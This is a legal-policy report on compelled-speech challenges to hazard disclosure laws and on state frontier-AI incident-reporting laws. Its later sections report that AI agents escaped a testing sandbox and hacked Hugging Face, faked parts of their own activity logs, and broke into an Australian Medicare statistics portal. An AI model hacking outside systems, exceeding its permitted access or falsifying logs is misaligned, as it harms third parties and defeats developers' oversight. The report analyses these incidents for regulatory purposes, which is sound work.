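Companies did go to court over hazard reporting, but they often had more promising arguments than a challenge to the duty itself. Solvent makers got their product off the toxic list by arguing that EPA had misread the word "toxic". A gold mining company won a dispute about trace metals in rock. Tesla kept much of its crash data secret by claiming competitive harm. Congress restricted access to worst-case scenarios because of fears of terrorism, without any company having to sue.

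These arguments also tend to give a company what it wants. A manufacturer that wins a trade-secret claim can withhold one chemical's name and still read its competitors' forms, whereas winning a broad free-speech challenge might end the whole program, including the parts the manufacturer finds useful.

Judges encourage the habit, because they generally avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case another way. In *Sindel*, the court therefore considered the confidentiality of lawyers' conversations first, and one of the two clients stayed anonymous on that ground. Judges also left the drug makers' First Amendment claim about prices in television advertisements undecided, because the companies won on other grounds.

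So a company with a good statutory argument may not need a speech claim, though it can bring both in one complaint, as the plaintiffs in the injury-log suit did. Companies did not always have a good statutory argument. In *Troy*, manufacturers lost on nearly all the 286 chemicals that EPA had added to its list. A free speech claim would have added a few pages to their case, and there is no sign that they thought it worth including.

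*The Government as Ventriloquist*, an essay from about 2012 by the law firm Wiley, offers a simpler explanation, that companies brought few First Amendment challenges to disclosure laws because the burdens were minimal and the policies "relatively uncontroversial". This is plausible for the chemical accident program, where public disclosure was a small part of the 2024 rule's expected cost. The explanation is useful because it comes from lawyers who wanted more such challenges. It also implies that companies tolerated these duties only while the burdens stayed small and the policies caused little controversy.

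### Did the earlier case law make a speech claim hopeless?

The strongest support for the older duties comes from a case about a 1998 Vermont law that required labels on products containing mercury, including fluorescent lamps. The label had to tell buyers that the product contained mercury and could not be thrown out with ordinary trash. Lamp manufacturers sued, and a trial judge blocked the law as it applied to them, partly because it forced them to speak against their will.

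The Second Circuit reversed that decision in *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001). The judges reasoned that the First Amendment protects commercial speech mainly so that accurate information can circulate, and that requiring companies to disclose accurate information serves that purpose. Vermont therefore needed only a rational connection between the label and its aim of reducing mercury pollution. It did not matter that most of that pollution came from other sources, such as coal-burning power plants. If a company had a legitimate interest in keeping a fact secret, property and trade-secret law would usually protect it.

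The judges then listed existing programs that would be at risk if the manufacturers won, including nutrition labels, cigarette warnings, securities disclosures, reports of pollutants discharged into water, and reports of toxic releases under section 313. They warned that a stricter test would "expose these long-established programs to searching scrutiny by unelected courts".

This is the closest the Toxics Release Inventory has come to judicial approval, but it still falls well short. Nobody in the case had challenged the inventory, so the court was describing what might follow from a different ruling. The manufacturers had also conceded that their labels were commercial speech, and a company filing a technical form might not concede that. The Second Circuit limited its decision to facts and said that a duty to express particular opinions would probably raise other issues.

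The warning was also somewhat overstated, because a disclosure program can survive searching scrutiny. The list included the reporting of campaign contributions, which the Supreme Court had already examined closely in *Buckley* and largely upheld.

Decisions like this one would have discouraged a lawyer thinking about a speech claim. The same court later upheld New York City's rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts, as Sherman (2019), in *A Warning for Environmental Warnings*, notes. But businesses won often enough to show that such claims were not hopeless:

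- In 1996 the Second Circuit sided with dairy producers who objected to labeling milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. Vermont had offered no reason for the label except consumers' curiosity.
- For years the D.C. Circuit reserved Zauderer review for rules against misleading advertising and applied the tougher Central Hudson review to other compelled commercial speech. The full court dropped that limit in the 2014 meat-label case.
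- A year later, in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, the same court still ruled against a disclosure about minerals that may have funded armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Companies had to state, in a report to the SEC and on their websites, if their products had not been found to be "conflict free".

The D.C. Circuit's record fits this explanation especially poorly, because that court hears many challenges to federal regulations, including several of those over the toxic chemical list. Manufacturers were arguing there about the meaning of "toxic" when the court's approach to compelled speech was comparatively friendly to business. The minerals case shows that a court could treat part of a filing as compelled speech three years before *NIFLA*.

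The timing of challenges also suggests that the old case law was not what held companies back. If it had been, they should have attacked the older duties after *NIFLA* made speech claims easier in 2018. But the main challenge to injury-log publication came in 2017, and free speech was not among the main objections to EPA's 2024 chemical accident rule.

Of the six explanations, the availability of better arguments best explains what companies did, though a long habit of not seeing forms as speech also contributed. The factual, stand-alone character of the reports explains less of the companies' behavior, but it suggests that the duties would survive a challenge.

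### The warnings that the Supreme Court spared

In *NIFLA*, the dissenting justices predicted a flood of lawsuits against ordinary disclosure laws. The majority replied that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. In *Compelled Speech and the Regulatory State* (2022), the legal scholar Alan Chen criticizes the majority for not explaining why its reasoning would not affect such laws.

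It is unclear whether the remark helps hazard reports. A form listing pounds of solvent concerns health and safety, but it doesn't warn anyone until somebody interprets it. The U.S. Supreme Court also did not say who must have considered a warning permissible. The Toxics Release Inventory, which has run since the 1980s, qualifies if acceptance by legislators and the public is enough. If courts must have accepted it, almost the only evidence is its place on the Second Circuit's list.

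Product warnings have been challenged in court much more often than filings, probably because a customer who reads a warning may decide not to buy the product. The same appeals court treated two of these health warnings quite differently.

In *CTIA v. Berkeley*, the wireless industry challenged a California city's rule about mobile phones. Shops had to tell customers that carrying a switched-on phone in a pocket or bra might expose them to more radiofrequency energy than federal guidelines allow, and refer them to the phone's instructions. Berkeley won in the trial court in 2016 and on appeal in 2017. The Supreme Court set the appeal ruling aside after *NIFLA*, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the rule again in 2019. The notice did little more than repeat what federal regulators already made phone makers put in their manuals. San Francisco had fared worse with an earlier and more detailed warning,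 which the same court blocked in 2011 while an appeal was pending. (The industry eventually defeated Berkeley's rule as well. In 2020 a trial judge found that it conflicted with federal regulation, so a statutory argument succeeded where the speech claim had failed.)

In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit voted two to one to block California's cancer warning for glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. California's Proposition 65 requires warnings about chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer, and the state listed glyphosate because an international cancer agency had classified it as probably carcinogenic. EPA and most other regulators had concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. California had proposed a version of the warning that reported the international agency's view and EPA's, but the majority rejected that too, because it thought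 the overall message was still that glyphosate is dangerous.

Phone retailers had to repeat a federal standard, while glyphosate sellers had to endorse one side of a scientific dispute, or at least carry a message that favored it. Reporting a worst-case distance is more like posting the phone notice, since EPA supplies the method and the company reports the result. A toxic release form is harder to classify. The company reports only how many pounds it released, but the form covers chemicals that EPA has declared toxic, and solvent makers resented that implication much as glyphosate's makers resented theirs.

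Proposition 65 was one of the long-established programs on the Second Circuit's 2001 list. Its inclusion did not protect the glyphosate warning from a successful legal challenge, but the program as a whole remains in force.

### Do compelled facts need protection?

Chen thinks the word "uncontroversial" could undermine much of ordinary regulation. The government routinely requires businesses to state facts, such as restaurant inspection grades and the calories in a candy bar. Under *NIFLA*, a company might admit that a figure is correct but call it controversial by disputing the need to publish it. If that were enough, any company could escape a disclosure law by objecting to it.

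Public disagreement makes the problem worse. Chen imagines a federal rule requiring the owner's manual of a gasoline car to state that most scientific evidence links climate change partly to human activity, including driving. The statement is true, but many Americans do not believe it. A court would have to decide whether a fact stops being uncontroversial once enough people reject it.

Chen identifies three harms that the right not to speak guards against in cases such as the compulsory flag salute: the government favors one viewpoint, other people may think the speaker agrees with it, and repeating the words may weaken the speaker's own beliefs. None of these applies with much force to a business stating a fact. A clinic could have put its own anti-abortion poster beside California's notice. Similarly, a factory can publish its emissions alongside a statement that they are legal and falling,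 and a corporation has no personal beliefs that filling in the form could weaken.

Chen argues that courts should uphold a required statement if it is true, reasonable in content and scope, and serves a legitimate purpose. Chen would make exceptions for political speech, loaded wording, heavy burdens and bad faith by the government. Chen also worries that a state that cannot require disclosure may turn to direct regulation, which can restrict a business more. California now faces a similar choice over climate risk.

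The case for stronger protection starts with *Riley*, in which the Supreme Court gave the example of a law requiring anyone who speaks in favor of a government project to begin with the average cost overrun on similar projects. Even if the figure were accurate and useful, the government would be choosing which fact the audience heard first. Justice Thomas has since written that the right not to speak covers facts "the speaker would rather avoid" as fully as opinions.

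The Wiley essay applies this to business, arguing that many newer disclosure laws aim to change behavior and only pretend to inform, that they make companies pay for the government's message, and that too many warnings lead people to ignore the ones that matter. The first point has some merit even for the older duties, because true statements can also be used to steer people. EPA hoped that "community pressure" would make chemical plants safer, and OSHA called its publication plan a nudge.

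Chen replies that the examples in *Riley* involve political debate, where an unwelcome fact dilutes the speaker's argument. This answers the example about cost overruns well but does not fully deal with the actual case, in which the Court protected people who were asking for money. Chen thinks the harm to them was slight, but the justices disagreed, and lower courts have to follow the justices.

Volokh takes *Riley* as settled law but still partly agrees with Chen. He notes that if courts treated every compelled fact as presumptively unconstitutional, they might have to narrow or strike down parts of the tax return, the census and the driver's license application, because these probably do not all use the least burdensome method available. That is a strong practical reason for courts to review a stand-alone duty to report facts less strictly. Chen and Volokh disagree about a good deal, but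 a yearly form stating how many pounds of ammonia a factory released would probably survive under either approach. A duty to give an opinion about the danger would be less secure, because Volokh's possible exception and Chen's proposed rule both cover only facts.

Chen's fears have so far come true only in part. Courts have used the newer cases against cancer warnings, content moderation reports and climate-risk reports, but they have not dismantled the older hazard programs. That may be because those programs are sound, or because nobody with a serious interest in ending them has asked a court to do so.

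### A lack of lawsuits is not a ruling

American courts decide the questions the parties raise. In *Webster v. Fall* (1925), the Supreme Court explained that questions that "merely lurk in the record", neither raised nor decided, do not count as precedent. So the judges who upheld EPA's list of toxic chemicals did not also hold that EPA may compel anyone to fill in the reporting form.

None of the closest cases settles the question. The Second Circuit mentioned toxic release reporting in a case about lamps. The D.C. Circuit upheld a requirement to file information with the SEC but did not rule on the objection to publishing it. The business groups withdrew their claim about injury logs before a judge ruled on it. A trial court decision may have gone unnoticed, but it would not bind other courts.

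In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court treated long acceptance as a reason to leave some warnings alone, and a judge would hesitate before striking down a program that has run for forty years without obvious harm to anyone's freedom of speech. A new law modeled on such a program would lack that history. Its drafters also can't assume that companies will remain as uninterested in challenging disclosure duties as they used to be. If Schauer is right that forces outside the law largely decide which disputes become constitutional ones, companies could start challenging the older duties even if the requirements themselves stay the same.

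## Frontier AI developers: what the state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have laws requiring frontier developers to report on catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The other two laws follow it closely and take effect in January 2027.

### Where the design came from

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher AI safety bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of academics to suggest another approach. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues), came out in June 2025.

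The group recommended adverse event reporting because testing before release cannot reveal every harm. FDA requires such reporting for drugs for much the same reason. Bommasani and colleagues favored a mixed system that would require developers to report and allow users to do so. It would initially cover a short, clearly defined list of harms, which the state could revise. Agencies that already regulate a field, such as health care, would receive the reports relevant to it.

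According to the California Assembly's analysis, SB 53 was meant to carry out the group's recommendations and took a "light-touch approach" that relied on transparency. It set no standards for companies' safety plans. When the analysis was written, the bill defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final version lowered the casualty threshold to 50 deaths or serious injuries.

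*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out SB 53, describes an arrangement in which the state trusts companies to design their own precautions, because they have most of the technical expertise, and then checks their claims. Ziosi and colleagues expect the companies' reports to give lawmakers better evidence for later rules. So far the law relies much more on trust than on verification, since it does not require an outside audit and gives the state no new power to inspect a developer's models or records.

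### Which companies SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The total includes later fine-tuning. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to improve it, the model crosses the line:

8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

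Most of the reporting duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up with less revenue has fewer duties, even if it trains an equally powerful model.

The definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than the figures for deaths and damage suggest. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

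- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

A model that gradually harms millions of people would therefore not count. Nor would a model that repeats dangerous information already available elsewhere.

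### What developers must publish

A large developer must write a safety framework, which the act calls a "frontier AI framework", and publish it on its own website. The state does not have to approve it. The framework must describe how the company:

- decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- reduces the risks it finds, and reviews those precautions before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
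- uses outside evaluators
- protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, from theft
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- manages risks from its own internal use of models, including models that get around oversight

The framework must also cover the use of national and international standards, internal governance, and how the company updates the framework. The company must review it at least once a year. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

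The act requires companies to describe how they approach each subject, but lets them choose the approach. A company could comply by setting a high threshold for danger and explaining it clearly. Once it publishes a framework, though, it must follow it, including any voluntary promises it contains, and the state can seek a penalty if it does not.

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of breaking such a promise. The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). No court appears to have considered the accusation.

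Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially changed frontier model. For smaller frontier developers, the report covers only basic product information: the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use, and the company's website and contact details.

Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and anything else they did under the framework. They may include this information in a system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model. A company that already publishes thorough system cards may therefore have little to add.

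Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The exception matters because risk assessments are uncertain, and a developer that honestly judged a model safe should not be penalized simply for being wrong.

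### What developers must tell the state

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency. The act lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and the result is death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
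4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens during a test designed to provoke such behavior.

The report gives the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The company must file the report within 15 days of discovering the incident and may amend it later.

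If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The shorter deadline is meant to get help to people in danger, so the developer may first contact an authority other than the Office of Emergency Services.

Members of the public can report incidents too. The online portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page accepts confidential reports from developers and the public. This is close to the mixed system that Bommasani and colleagues recommended, but an outsider will rarely know that a model has deceived its developer.

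Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally, including models the public may never see. They must do this every three months unless they tell the office in writing that they will follow another reasonable schedule.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March and uses it to write code until releasing it in September. The public receives the transparency report only in September. Under the default schedule, the state should by then have received summaries of any risk assessments the developer made of the model during those months. If the developer assesses the risk as low, the summary can be short, since the act does not specify how detailed it must be.

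### Who sees the reports, and what the penalties are

California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests. The legislature said that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff who specifically need them.

The office or the state's Attorney General may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

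Each year, the office sends the legislature and governor a report that combines information about the incidents it has reviewed and leaves out identifying details. The first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, a listing of agency deadlines. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office may find it hard to say much about an incident without revealing whose model was involved.

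The Attorney General must produce a similar annual report on warnings from employees. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Their warnings give the state information that doesn't depend on the company's own account.

A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement, or violates its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them, so they would not owe this penalty for failing to report. The $1 million maximum is small compared with the $500 million revenue threshold for being a large developer.

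### A hack outside the definition

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's models had escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Pho (2026) writes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the act did not cover the hack. This is probably because of how the act defines its four kinds of incident. The first and third require death or bodily injury. The second requires a catastrophic risk to materialize, and a break-in that hurts nobody and costs far less than $1 billion is unlikely to qualify. The fourth concerns models that deceive their own developer, and a model can seriously damage another company without doing that.

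State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed bill, told Pho that the law's failure to cover the hack was a mistake. The gap exists because the law starts with a short list of severe harms, as the expert group had recommended. A short list is easier for companies to apply and produces fewer trivial reports, but it also excludes near misses, which may be the most useful warnings of a catastrophe.

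California may add to these requirements. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described as reviving parts of the vetoed bill. The resulting recommendations, released on November 18, would expand incident reporting, have the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and let the state order an emergency shutdown. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), also proposed power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

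These are only proposals. If the legislature adopts them, companies would have to meet the state's standards as well as describe their own.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The changes brought the act much closer to California's SB 53, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The version of the bill on the Illinois General Assembly's website uses California's definition of catastrophic risk.

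| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
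| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's reporting period can also start sooner. Under the bill text from the New York State Senate, the 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it cannot gain time by delaying its own conclusion. As in California, developers have 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger.

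New York gives its regulator more power. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules under the act. The duties may therefore become more specific. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the new office, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* gives the penalty for not filing, or for leaving false information uncorrected, as $1,000 a day.

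New York allows the same redactions to published documents as California does. It also exempts incident reports from public records requests when the office shares them with other agencies, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

The main new requirement in Illinois is that large developers hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the act. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the other two states. The audit provides some of the verification that SB 53 lacks. Like California, Illinois requires large developers to publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries go to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes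 AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

### Attempts to replace the state laws

Congress could end these duties by overriding the state laws, without any court ruling on speech. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that states were still moving forward with AI regulation six months later.

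The order also drew on the compelled speech argument, directing the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might require AI companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. Businesses had usually raised that objection themselves.

Two drafts in Congress would go further than the order. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither appears to have become law by early December 2026.

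Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as the state's, and a developer could then comply with that rule instead. The federal rule would not have to require developers to report to California.

### xAI's lawsuit over training data

The first prominent free speech challenge to an AI disclosure law concerns a different California statute, AB 2013. That law covers generative AI systems released since 2022 and available to Californians. Developers must publish on their websites a "high-level summary" of their training data that addresses twelve topics. The law does not address catastrophic risk, and SB 53's computing threshold does not apply.

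A training-data summary can be fairly uninformative. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's chatbot, Grok, was trained on a particular drawing. The summary might name a data source and the period of collection, but California's law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

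xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The company, which also owns the social network X, argued that the law compelled speech, took its property without compensation and was too vague. Its main practical complaint was about secrecy. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

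Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court in Los Angeles refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, applied Central Hudson review, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

xAI had tried to get a stricter test in two ways. It pointed to the law's exemptions for systems used only for security, aircraft operation or national defense, and argued that these made the law depend on the content of speech. It also suggested that lawmakers were partly worried about bias in AI, which would make the disclosures politically controversial, like the abortion notice in *NIFLA*. LawAI, a legal research group, found the first argument weak because exemptions based on a system's purpose do not obviously favor any message. It noted that AB 2013 doesn't ask companies to report on bias at all, which is a good answer to the second. Whatever lawmakers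 had in mind, a company can describe its datasets without taking a position on bias.

On appeal, the parties disputed whether the summaries are commercial speech. *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (MLex, 2026) reports that California's brief called them "classic commercial speech" because they help people choose between AI models. A supporting brief in *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) argued that commercial speech covers more than offers to sell something. *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (Moreno, 2026) quotes xAI's view that Bernal's ruling was "flawed from top to bottom".

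The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, nine days after its climate ruling. That ruling probably helps California. A developer knows what data it used, much as a company knows how much gas it burned, and can describe the data without predicting anything. The link to a buyer's decision is weaker. Some customers care a great deal where a chatbot's training data came from, but many have probably never thought about it, and the judges would not accept such a link for content moderation reports in *X Corp.*

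California could also have trouble showing that vague summaries do much good, as Central Hudson review requires. Demanding more detail would make the summaries more useful but would also strengthen xAI's trade-secret claim.

The court had not published a decision as of November 28. Its ruling will concern only a preliminary injunction, but what it decides about commercial speech could guide the federal judges in California who would hear any similar challenge to SB 53.

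### No speech challenge to the frontier laws so far

No company or trade association appears to have challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 on free speech grounds. xAI filed a second suit in April 2026, but it concerns Colorado's AI Act, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit*.

The absence of a lawsuit means little for New York and Illinois, where companies do not yet have to report anything. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and it notes that major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. A developer that has just asked California for a stronger law would also look inconsistent if it sued to overturn the current one.

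A trade association could sue on behalf of its members, as business groups did over climate reporting requirements. A company that decides to publish less than it does now would also have a new reason to object to SB 53. A successful challenge would not necessarily invalidate the whole law, because it has a severability clause.

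## How far frontier AI reporting resembles the older duties

If a company sues over SB 53, it will probably compare the act to California's climate-risk law, which the Ninth Circuit has blocked. The state will compare it to the reports that factories and drug makers have filed for decades. Each comparison fits only part of the act, because the act's three main reporting duties differ in who reads the report and how much opinion it contains.

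| Duty | Recipient | Publisher | Content | Agreed method | License at stake | No-admission clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case scenarios | EPA | Nobody online, but federal reading rooms hold copies | A calculation | Yes, with assumptions set by EPA | No | None known |
| Toxic releases | EPA | EPA | Counts, many of them estimates | Partly | No | None known |
| Drug adverse events | FDA | FDA | Events | Fixed definitions | Usually | Yes |
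| Injury logs | The employer keeps them, and some file with OSHA | OSHA | Events and counts | Fixed definitions | No | Yes |
| Crash reports | NHTSA | NHTSA, except for confidential fields | Events | Fixed definitions | No federal license | None in the instructions |
| Climate-risk reports (blocked) | The public | The company | Forecasts and strategy | No | No | None known |
| SB 53 incident reports | California's Office of Emergency Services | Nobody, apart from an anonymized yearly report | Events, with some judgement | Partly | No | None |
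| SB 53 internal-use summaries | The same office | Nobody | Risk assessments | No | No | None |
| SB 53 frameworks and transparency reports | The public | The company | Policies, product facts, test results and risk assessments | No | No | None |

The content column matters most, since the Ninth Circuit's recent rulings have been kinder to reports of fact than to reports of opinion.

### Incident reports, drug reports and injury logs

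An SB 53 incident report gives a government agency a short account of something that has already happened. A drug maker's report that a patient had liver failure does the same. In both cases, the company can comply without changing what it tells its customers.

The two duties have different reporting thresholds, though. A drug maker must report a patient's illness even if it believes the drug was not the cause. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a frontier developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

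A developer therefore has to report only after reaching a damaging conclusion about its own model. If it honestly doubts the connection, it can stay silent. FDA avoided this problem by leaving cause out of its general rule. Employers fall in between, because they must decide whether work caused an injury but not whether they were at fault.

A developer that reports deception by its model is in effect saying that the model made a catastrophe more likely. It could challenge the reporting duty as compelled speech, arguing that the state forced it to express an opinion. A report that someone stole a model's weights and that a person was hurt as a result is much closer to plain fact.

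Keeping incident reports confidential makes the duty to file them harder for California to defend. In the climate case, the majority treated a company's own emissions figures as commercial speech because investors use them. The state could not easily make the same argument about reports that investors cannot see. It would have to rely on decisions about stand-alone filings, such as the hedge fund's, and on the Ninth Circuit's hint in *NetChoice* that a duty to report other kinds of risk to the government might be acceptable. These would probably be enough to defend a requirement to report an event, but no court has ruled on the question.

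### One breach under three rules

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was working on a research task about medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that the Australian government released. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. Early on June 19, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. It retrieved both public and non-public data.

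OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review of "billions" of past training and evaluation runs. On September 10, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. That was 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI had documented it. Agency staff first saw the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

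The harm appears to have been slight. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or passwords, or deleted anything. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said nobody believed at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information. Albanese was angrier about the delay, which he said took "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI apologized, and its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says that the access happened during internal training and evaluation and that the company should have handled its response better.

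The breach almost certainly falls outside the definition of a critical safety incident in California's SB 53. Nobody stole or altered the model's weights, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI arguably lost control of its agent, but nobody was hurt. The remaining criterion is deception of the developer, and nothing in the published account suggests that the agent misled OpenAI.

California interpreted a more serious case similarly. Jonathan Snow, an official at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. About 700 agents took part in that attack.

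The Hugging Face case was less clear-cut than Snow's answer suggests. Later that month, outside investigators reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that the act has an exclusion for safety tests, but it covers only tests designed to provoke deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The state could have argued that the incident was reportable, though it would also have had to show that the faked logs were evidence of a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

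Even if the Medicare breach had qualified, Australia might not have heard about it any sooner. OpenAI would have had to report it within 15 days of discovering it, by August 27 at the latest. But the report would have gone to California, and the act does not mention passing such reports to foreign governments.

**The drug rule.** A comparable event for a drug maker might be a mild rash that clears up without treatment. It isn't serious, so the 15-day deadline would not apply. The company would still have to include it in its next periodic report, even if it blamed the patient's soap. (This comparison slightly flatters the drug rule, which covers drugs on the market. OpenAI's agent was internal, and FDA has separate rules for drugs still in trials.)

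Under the injury rule, an employer would not have to record a comparable event, such as a pallet that falls from a shelf and misses everyone.

So the injury rule would also miss a harmless event, and SB 53 is not much more lenient about injuries, since a single injury makes a developer's loss of control over a model reportable. The bigger difference is the kind of harm each activity tends to cause. Warehouse work mostly injures people, and the log records those injuries. AI agents have mostly broken into computers, and SB 53 generally counts property damage only above $1 billion. The federal crash order's property damage threshold for automated driving systems is $1,000.

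Shortly before passing the bill, California's legislature narrowed the definition by limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is sensible, but the drug rule achieves something similar by giving minor events a longer deadline instead of ignoring them.

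KQED contrasts SB 53 with California's data breach law, which requires hacked companies to disclose the breach. But a victim can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. Hugging Face detected its intruders, while Services Australia seems to have learned of its breach from OpenAI. The developer has the agent's logs, so it is the obvious party to report.

A better definition would still have allowed the delay, because SB 53's deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI took up to eight weeks to find this one. SB 53 does not require developers to search for incidents, just as drug makers do not have to search hospitals for side effects. But developers can search their own logs, whereas drug makers have no access to patients' records, so a law could require developers to search regularly.

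### Internal-use summaries and worst-case scenarios

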